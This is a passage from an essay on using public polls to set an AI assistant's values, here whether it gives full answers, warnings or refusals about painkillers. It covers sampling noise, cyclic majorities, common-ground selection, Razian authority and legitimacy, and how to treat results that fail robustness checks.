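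The first vote did not show that a third of participants liked W best. The counting rule is at fault, because it gave those people a reason to hide their first choice. To find out what they prefer, the developer could ask them to compare the options in a separate survey that has no effect on the outcome. But people who dislike the result of a fair vote cannot complain merely because others voted strategically, since they could have done the same.

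Dowding argues that nearly everyone votes strategically in a broad sense, even though strategic voting in elections might seem rare, perhaps 5% to 10% of votes at most. His reason is that the person a voter would most like to see in office is seldom on the ballot. A participant who picks the best of four prepared responses is in the same position, so her vote can be honest without showing what she would have chosen from an unlimited list.

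### Asking the same question twice

A result can change by chance because a new sample contains different people. In the medical poll, F leads on first choices by one percentage point. With 1,000 participants, that lead would typically vary by about 2.6 points from one sample to the next, so a second poll could easily put W or R ahead. The two-to-one majorities would almost certainly appear again. The poll is therefore good evidence of a cycle but provides hardly any evidence about which response has the most first choices.

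Smaller samples are much less reliable. If 60% of the public prefers one response to another, a random sample of 17 people, about as many as OpenAI had per prompt, will favor the less popular response about 20% of the time.

The same people may also answer differently on another day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six pairs of patients came up repeatedly, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to disguise the repetition. In the second of two studies, which had 82 participants, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, but departed from it about 12% to 14% of the time on controversial pairs. In earlier research that the paper cites, 8% to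 20% of participants changed their answer to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, had similar results. It analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

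These studies measured individuals, and random changes partly cancel out in a large group. Suppose 67% of participants prefer F to W, but each gives the opposite answer 15% of the time. About 62% would then choose F, so it would still win by a smaller margin. Such changes could reverse a close result or one from a small sample, but they are very unlikely to reverse a two-to-one majority among 1,000 people.

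Some changes are systematic, however. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' features over time, while others seemed to vary unpredictably. If people change their answers after thinking more about a question, the later answers may deserve more weight. If they were tired or distracted, the developer should average out the variation. The developer often cannot tell which has happened from the choices alone, and may have to ask people for their reasons.

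When a developer tests a new list of options, it should also repeat the old list with a comparable group. If 15% of people change their answers when the list stays the same, then 15% changing their answers when the list is new is no evidence that the new option made a difference.

### Common ground among unlimited statements

A developer might hope to avoid a fixed list of options by using a language model, which can write a practically unlimited number of statements. The Habermas machine, an AI system that looks for a statement a group can share, drafts statements from members' opinions and lets them vote on four finalists. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose a statement that would be acceptable compared with all the statements a model might have written, not just the few that people see.

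Under one definition, a statement is common ground if no group of participants can block it. A group that makes up 30% of participants can block a statement if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set makes up more than 70% of what the model would write. A larger group needs a smaller set. Because an endless supply of statements may always contain one that everybody likes better, the definition also requires a group to agree on a small extra share of alternatives before it can block anything.

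Chooi and colleagues proved that some statement always survives if there is any slack, and that a simple procedure will probably find one. The developer has the model write a batch of statements, then asks randomly chosen participants, one at a time, to strike out the statement they like least until only one remains. The number of statements needed depends on the slack and the certainty the developer wants, but not on the size of the population. Halving the slack requires roughly four times as many statements, and no method can do much better in the worst case. With slack of 10 percentage points and 95% certainty, their formula gives about 10,800 statements. In simulations where a language model played the participants, 20 statements and 20 participants were usually enough.

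This procedure removes the dependence on a short list, but the result still depends on how often the model writes each kind of statement. Suppose there are only two possible statements, and 60% of participants prefer A while 40% prefer B. If the model writes B 61% of the time, the 40% can block A, because B makes up more than the 60% of statements they need. The 60% cannot block B, because they need A to make up more than 40% of statements and it makes up only 39%. B wins, although most participants prefer A. If the model wrote each statement half the time, A would win. The developer could therefore change the result by adjusting the model's instructions, without removing any statement or changing anyone's preferences.

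Chooi and colleagues consider this dependence partly desirable. They imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and occasionally insults a minority. A rule that ignored duplicates would treat the neutral summaries as one option, so a slight majority could choose the insult. Under the blocking rule, the minority can block the insult because nearly everything else the model writes is better. Near-duplicates therefore don't always distort the result. A statement's frequency can show that it is mainstream, but only if the model is a fair source of statements.

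They acknowledge that participants need to find the source of the statements broadly acceptable. In their simulations, the model wrote each statement from the point of view of a randomly chosen participant, so the statements depended on who was in the population. The developer still chooses the model and its instructions, so a robustness check should vary those too.

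## Whether a failed robustness check removes authority or only lowers weight

Suppose the developer in the original medical poll adopts full answers (F), the plurality winner. A robustness check then shows that refusals (R) would have won if answers with warnings (W) had not been on the list. The developer has to decide whether it can still present F as the public's decision, and its critics have to decide whether the poll gives them any reason to accept F.

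### Orders and evidence

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes the problem as whether anything can justify subjecting one person's will to another's. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Hershovitz (2003) explains Raz's answer by comparing requests with orders.

If a friend asks you to help carry her groceries, you weigh the request against everything else you have to do. When Mary orders her son Patrick to wash the dishes, she does not expect him to weigh her order against a game of tennis. Her order gives him a reason to wash the dishes and a second reason not to act on some of his other reasons. Raz calls this second reason an exclusionary reason. Patrick may still think about tennis, as long as it does not affect what he does.

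An order also binds largely regardless of its content. A parent can tell a child to go to the store with his brother or tell him not to, and either instruction gives the child a reason to obey. Raz allows, though, that a clearly mistaken order may not bind anyone.

Evidence works differently because it can be stronger or weaker. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that most people could live with full answers. It expects F to win the poll 90% of the time if they could and 30% if they could not. After F wins, the developer should be 75% confident that they could. If it then learns that the menu favored F, so that F would have won 60% of the time even if most people could not live with full answers, its confidence should drop to 60%. An order does not seem to weaken in this way, since Patrick either has to wash the dishes or he doesn't.

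Raz also thinks the usual way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second person would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by obeying than by deciding for himself. In one of Hershovitz's examples, Andy knows nothing about medicine and does better by following his doctor's orders. Dave, who is a doctor, would do worse by following his mother's folk remedies, so she has no authority over him on medical matters.

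In the medical poll, the public would give the order and the developer would receive it. The developer already has reasons to protect users and to respect their choices. By Raz's test, the poll has authority if the developer would act on those reasons better by following the poll than by using its own judgment. A failed robustness check counts against the poll's authority, because a poll in which any of three responses can win, depending on the options listed, is a poor guide.

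Raz adds that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticizes this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. If Raz is right, keeping a failed check secret would further weaken the poll's claim to authority, because outsiders could not tell whether they had good reason to follow the poll.

### Users who receive no orders

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, conclude that choosing an AI system's values raises a more pressing question about coercion than about authority. An assistant that refuses a medical question does not order the user to do anything, and a self-driving car that will not exceed a certain speed does not command its passenger to slow down. If anyone coerces the passenger, it is the people who set the limit, through the car.

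For users, then, the main question is whether the developer may legitimately impose a response on people who disagree with it. Raz called an authority "legitimate" only if people have a duty to obey it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* notes that some philosophers treat that duty as separate from legitimacy.

Steingrüber and Baum argue that users are not coerced if they can easily go elsewhere. Someone whose assistant refuses to buy meat can use another assistant or go to the store, just as a customer of a vegan supermarket can shop somewhere else. If that assistant became the only practical way to buy food, they would have a much stronger complaint. A failed robustness check therefore matters more for an assistant that a clinic requires all its patients to use than for one of several competing chatbots.

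But switching assistants does not protect other people. A mother who fears that her teenage son will get a full answer about overdoses cannot prevent that by choosing a more cautious assistant for herself.

Authority still matters for the developer. If it has promised to follow the vote, it should set aside some of its other reasons, such as the money it would make from a different response. If it asked only for advice, as in most exercises so far, the result is closer to a request, which the developer can weigh and decline. A failed check can therefore remove authority only where the developer has promised to follow the result. It can also undermine a developer that cites the public's decision as a reason for others to comply.

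### Whether legitimacy comes in degrees

A failed check could easily make a result weaker evidence, but it is harder to see how it could make the result somewhat less legitimate. Brinkmann writes in *Degrees of Legitimacy* (2024) that most philosophers assume an institution is either legitimate or not. Many of them think of legitimacy as a right to rule, and people seem either to have a right or to lack it. Allen Buchanan was skeptical of degrees of legitimacy for this reason, though he later became more sympathetic. N. P. Adams is also skeptical. Philip Pettit accepts that legitimacy could come in degrees but prefers an all-or-nothing notion for practical reasons.

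A growing minority disagrees. José Luis Martí thinks people owe more respect to more legitimate institutions, and that as this respect increases it can add duties one at a time, such as accepting punishment for disobedience, then not interfering, and finally obeying. Andrea Sangiovanni thinks an institution's legitimacy depends on how many kinds of reasons its decisions exclude and on the weight of the new reasons they create.

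Sangiovanni's idea could give "lower weight" a definite meaning for a binding poll. A result that passed its check might exclude both the developer's commercial interests and its staff's opinions about medical advice as reasons to overrule it, while a result that failed might exclude only the commercial interests. The developer could then overrule F because doctors had found that full answers led to poisonings, but not because refusals cost less to produce.

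Brinkmann doubts that any existing account of degrees of legitimacy succeeds. He imagines a bad government that orders a necessary quarantine during a pandemic. The order greatly changes what citizens ought to do, because they already have a duty not to spread disease, but it gives the government no new right to rule them. So an institution's decisions can have more effect on people's reasons without the institution becoming more legitimate. He concludes that anyone who speaks of degrees of legitimacy has to explain what they are.

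He also distinguishes legitimacy from the conditions that produce it, which probably do come in degrees. Similarly, an exam can be marked out of 100 even though students either pass or fail. A poll's fairness could vary by degrees while its legitimacy did not, and a failed check might count against its fairness without making it illegitimate.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore assumes that legitimacy comes in degrees. She discusses using AI models to consult hundreds of millions of people about an AI constitution, and concedes that the resulting document would have "limited legitimacy" because the people consulted might not represent humanity. But she points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this exclusion and kept the constitutions. Her comparison shows that a flawed document can be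 worth building on, but not that it was partly legitimate from the start, since people sometimes improve an institution that had no right to rule them.

A developer can treat a fragile result as provisional before philosophers settle this question, by keeping it in force for one year instead of three or by making it easier to challenge.

### The case for removing authority

The rankings in the medical poll form a cycle, so anyone who knows them can make any of the three responses win by choosing which pair to offer. If the developer then tells the losers to accept the public's decision, it is in effect asking them to accept the decision of whoever chose the pair. In Raz's terms, they would be subjecting their will to that person's, and that person needs her own claim to authority.

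Hershovitz describes an ideal of democracy in which people bind themselves by deciding together, so that no group simply rules over another. A result falls well short of this ideal if the person who chose the options could have reversed it at will by offering different ones.

Calling such a result democratic can also protect the author from criticism. If a product manager announced on her own that the assistant would give full answers, critics could ask for her reasons and attack them. Once F has won a public vote, she can say that the public has spoken, and her critics seem to be attacking the public. Without the label, she would have to defend the choice herself.

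This is a good reason to reject a steered result, but it is less convincing when the author wrote the list of options honestly. F needed votes as well as a favorable list. If the staff listed the three obvious responses before they knew how anyone would rank them, they affected the result without choosing it, much as someone who shuffles a deck affects who gets the best cards. The case for rejecting the result is stronger if they ran a pilot survey first, because they then had the information they needed to choose it.

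The argument could also remove authority from almost every vote. When policies vary along several dimensions, a majority would nearly always prefer some option that nobody offered, so most laws would fail the same test. Supporters can reply that only reasonable sets of options count. But then someone has to decide which sets are reasonable, and that person gains much of the power that the argument was meant to take from whoever chose the options.

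Passing a robustness check also isn't enough to give a decision authority. A chief executive who always ranks F first, W second and R third would pick the highest-ranked response on any list, so her preference between any two responses would never depend on what else was offered. Her decisions would pass every check, but she would have no better claim to speak for the public than anyone else.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that public preferences should not determine an AI system's values, even if those preferences are perfectly consistent. They want developers to aim for competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to let preferences decide only among options that respect those limits. One of their reasons is that people tend to reward answers that agree with them, even when those answers are wrong. Kazeev and Phan would reject an assistant that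 falsely reassures users about a painkiller, even if a large majority stably preferred it.

Someone who thinks a failed check removes authority can accept all of this and say that stability is necessary for authority but not sufficient. They then have to explain why it is necessary when no acceptable counting rule can guarantee it.

### The case for lowering the weight

Under every acceptable rule, some combinations of preferences produce results that depend on the options offered, so a failed check may show only how opinion is divided. The participants in the medical poll did nothing wrong by disagreeing in a way that made the majority preferences form a cycle, and it would be strange to ignore them for that reason. A developer can give their votes less weight and still learn from them.

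The assistant also has to do something when a user asks about painkillers. If the developer throws out the poll, the developer usually decides instead, and nobody has checked that decision for robustness. Suppose three managers decide by majority vote, and one ranks the responses as the F group does, another as the W group does and the third as the R group does. Their majority preferences then form the same cycle as the public's, and they may never notice it.

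A model that receives no public input is not neutral either. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the apparent values of 25 leading AI models with answers to the World Values Survey. The models' values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed, and some were more secular or more individualist than those of any society.

The developer could turn to experts instead. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a rule called "maximize expected choiceworthiness," which the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend for people who are unsure which moral view is correct. The experts estimate how likely each view is to be right, score each option according to each view, and choose the option with the highest average score. An invented example with two views shows how this works:

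| Response | Score if respecting choice matters most | Score if preventing harm matters most | Average with a 40% chance for the first view | Average with an 80% chance for the first view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| W | 7 | 8 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| R | 0 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

As long as the scores and probabilities stay fixed, this method passes every robustness check, because removing a losing response does not change the others' averages. But W wins if the experts give the first view a 40% chance of being right, and F wins if they give it 80%, and reasonable experts could disagree by that much. The result depends on the experts' opinions about morality rather than on the menu, and a robustness check would never reveal this.

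Supporters of removal can answer that throwing out a poll need not return the choice to the developer, because the developer could ask an outside organization to run a better poll. That would be preferable if it could happen quickly. But given the preferences in the medical poll, a second poll may find the same cycle.

An unstable result can also rule options out. Suppose the developer adds a fourth response, in which the assistant promotes a sponsor's painkiller instead of answering (P). Every participant ranks P last and keeps the other three in the same order. The four responses make 11 possible menus of two or more, and plurality rule gives these winners:

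| Winner | Menus on which it wins |
|---|---|
| F | F and W; F and P; F, W and R; F, W and P; all four |
| W | W and R; W and P; W, R and P |
| R | R and F; R and P; R, F and P |
| P | None |

The developer cannot learn from the poll which of F, W and R the public wants, but it can learn that everyone prefers all three to P. Adding more responses would not change that preference. If the developer threw out the whole poll because F had failed its check, it would also throw out the finding against P, which may be the response that earns it the most money.

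People will rarely agree this completely in real polls. When they do, the developer may have been able to reach the same conclusion without asking anybody. Steingrüber and Baum raise the related worry that, with democratic methods in general, what everyone can agree on may be too little to guide an AI system. Someone then has to add to it, which raises the question of coercion again. In this example, somebody still has to choose among the three remaining responses. The developer can use other evidence for that, such as how often users harm themselves after each kind of answer, but it should then say that it based the choice on that evidence and not on the public's decision.

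If a developer agrees to obey a poll and then gives the result less weight after seeing it, the developer has treated a binding decision as advice. It could avoid this by stating before the poll which reasons would allow it to depart from a result that fails a robustness check. Those reasons should not include commercial ones.

### The case for changing nothing

Defenders of the original result can begin with Raz's point that authority does not depend on content. A child cannot ignore an instruction to go to the store merely because his parent might have told him to stay home. People who drive on the right because the law requires it would have had just as much reason to drive on the left if the law had required that. Likewise, the fact that the poll could have produced R does not by itself show that F lacks authority.

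Courts treat their own judgments similarly. Hershovitz mentions *res judicata*, the legal doctrine that a binding judgment replaces the original claim, so the parties cannot rely on that claim again. A losing party can appeal because the trial was unfair, but usually not because a different jury might have decided otherwise.

Ingham separates the claim that the people prefer one party to another from the claim that a democratic voting rule ranked that party higher. A failed check casts doubt on the first claim but not on the second, and proceduralists need only the second. Ingham quotes the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, who observes that populists often set an alleged popular will against actual election results. A critic who sets aside F because R would have won another poll risks doing something similar. The comparison is a little unfair, because the critic has participants' actual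 rankings and is not inventing their wishes. But those rankings give W's supporters an equally good argument against R.

Raz's own test does not fit this position well, because it measures only whether people do better by obeying. Hershovitz thinks this is a mistake for governments. People often object to decisions made behind closed doors, even good ones. He argues that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right." Darwall (2011) objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that Raz's test offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. You might manage your money better by obeying a shrewd neighbor, but that does not entitle her to give you orders.

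The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that a law deserves respect, whatever its merits, because a community settled on it through a fair procedure. People may still try to repeal the law, but they should not ignore it in the meantime. By the same reasoning, the R group in the poll could campaign for a new vote while accepting F as the assistant's default for now.

On this view, a failed check gives people a reason to find out who chose the options and why they left any out. The result still stands if they find nothing wrong.

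Waldron has in mind a community whose members disagree but need a common decision. Users of an assistant may not need one. The developer could let each adult choose among F, W and R, and hold a vote only on the default or on what the assistant tells children. Many of the people affected were also not polled. Hershovitz's ideal of citizens binding themselves does not easily extend to a random sample of 1,000 people binding everyone else, even if everyone had an equal chance of being selected.

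A second difficulty is what Steingrüber and Baum call the bootstrapping problem. Every democratic procedure rests on moral assumptions, for example that votes should be equal or that discussion should include everyone. Some of the people affected may reasonably reject those assumptions, and the procedure cannot justify them, because its results cannot justify anything until the assumptions are justified. The same is true of a menu. If the developer says that F is binding because the process was fair, the R group can ask who decided that the list was fair.

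Steingrüber and Baum do not think this objection is decisive, and the alternatives have the same problem. Somebody has to decide who counts as a moral expert and justify giving a company's executives the final say. Perhaps the best a proceduralist can do is rely on assumptions that most people on every side accept, such as equal votes. Few people would accept a rule that lets the company writing the options leave out whatever it dislikes.

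Some outcomes are also unacceptable whatever procedure produces them. Hershovitz thinks that a fair procedure could lose its claim to obedience if it kept producing disastrous results. So even a proceduralist may need limits like those Kazeev and Phan propose, although whoever writes the limits will also influence which options are offered.

Process and outcome are less separate than this case suggests, because a long series of failed checks is itself a fault in the process. If one result in 20 changes with the list of options, that is weak evidence of unfairness, and the process may be sound. But if 19 change, participants have little influence over what happens, and it is hard to call the process fair to them even if no one meant to steer it.

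### Checking only unwelcome results

A developer that can discard any result that fails a check can easily get rid of results it dislikes. Suppose each alternative menu has a 10% chance of reversing a result, independently of the others. A developer that keeps trying menus until one reverses the result will find one within ten menus 65% of the time, and within 20 menus 88% of the time. Real menus overlap, so the true figures would probably be lower, but they would still rise with each attempt.

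The developer could misuse these checks without lying. It could adopt the results it liked without testing them and report only that an unwelcome result had "failed a robustness check." It could also protect a welcome result by testing it only against menus nearly identical to the original.

To prevent this, the developer should publish the alternative menus and the standard for failure before anyone votes, apply them to every result, and report every check it runs. An outside organization could choose the menus, ideally with suggestions from people who expect to lose the vote. These measures make selective checking easier to detect, but a developer could still avoid a failed check by running none, and would have a strong incentive to do so if a failure removed all authority. A rule that an unchecked result counts for no more than a failed one would remove that incentive.

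If a failed check returns the decision to the developer, the developer gains from every failure and will look for more. If the original winner stays in force, a developer that chose the options to steer the result keeps what it wanted. An outside body could avoid both problems by choosing a temporary default until the next vote. If the options were chosen honestly, keeping the original winner would often make sense, since at least some public process selected it.

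### Four polls that fail the check

How much the three positions disagree depends on why the result was fragile, and the reason differs across four variants. In the first, the developer honestly offers F, W and R, and the rankings form a cycle. In the second, the developer removes R because refusals drive customers away, and F beats W. In the third, participants misunderstand the responses, and many think W means warnings without an answer. In the fourth, F beats W by 50.4% to 49.6% among 1,000 people, but W wins when the developer repeats the poll with a longer list.

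| Variant | Remove authority | Lower weight | Change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest menu with a cycle | F loses its authority | F's win says little about F against W or R, but the poll can still rule out worse responses | F stands |
| Steered menu | F loses its authority | The vote shows only that people prefer F to W | F falls, because the process was unfair |
| Confused participants | F loses its authority if clearer options reverse the result | The vote counts for little until people understand the options | F stands only if the organizers explained the options properly |
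| Near-tie | F stands if the longer list did not cause the reversal | The vote shows that support is almost equal | F stands |

The positions disagree most clearly about the first variant, but two of them are compatible. A developer that promised to obey the poll could keep F for the agreed period, because the vote was fair, and still admit that the vote is poor evidence that the public prefers F to the alternatives. It would be wrong to use F's victory to argue that other companies should also give full answers. The case for removing the vote's authority is weak here unless the staff knew enough about participants' opinions to predict the winner.

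Everyone rejects the steered result, though for different reasons. The vote is still evidence about F and W, as long as the developer admits that it left out refusals and that most participants would have chosen them over F.

Confusion among respondents makes it harder to defend leaving a poll's result unchanged. Governments do not cancel elections because some voters were confused, but the organizers of a poll write the options themselves, and if many people misread option W, the organizers probably described it badly. Asking again with clearer wording takes little effort, so there is seldom a good reason to insist on the first result.

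In the near-tie, F's lead is smaller than the typical sampling error, so the longer list may not have caused the change in winner. If W sometimes wins on the original list too, the menu's author did not decide the result, and the argument for removing authority does not apply. The sample then worked partly as a lottery between F and W, which is tolerable when about half of the public would be disappointed either way.
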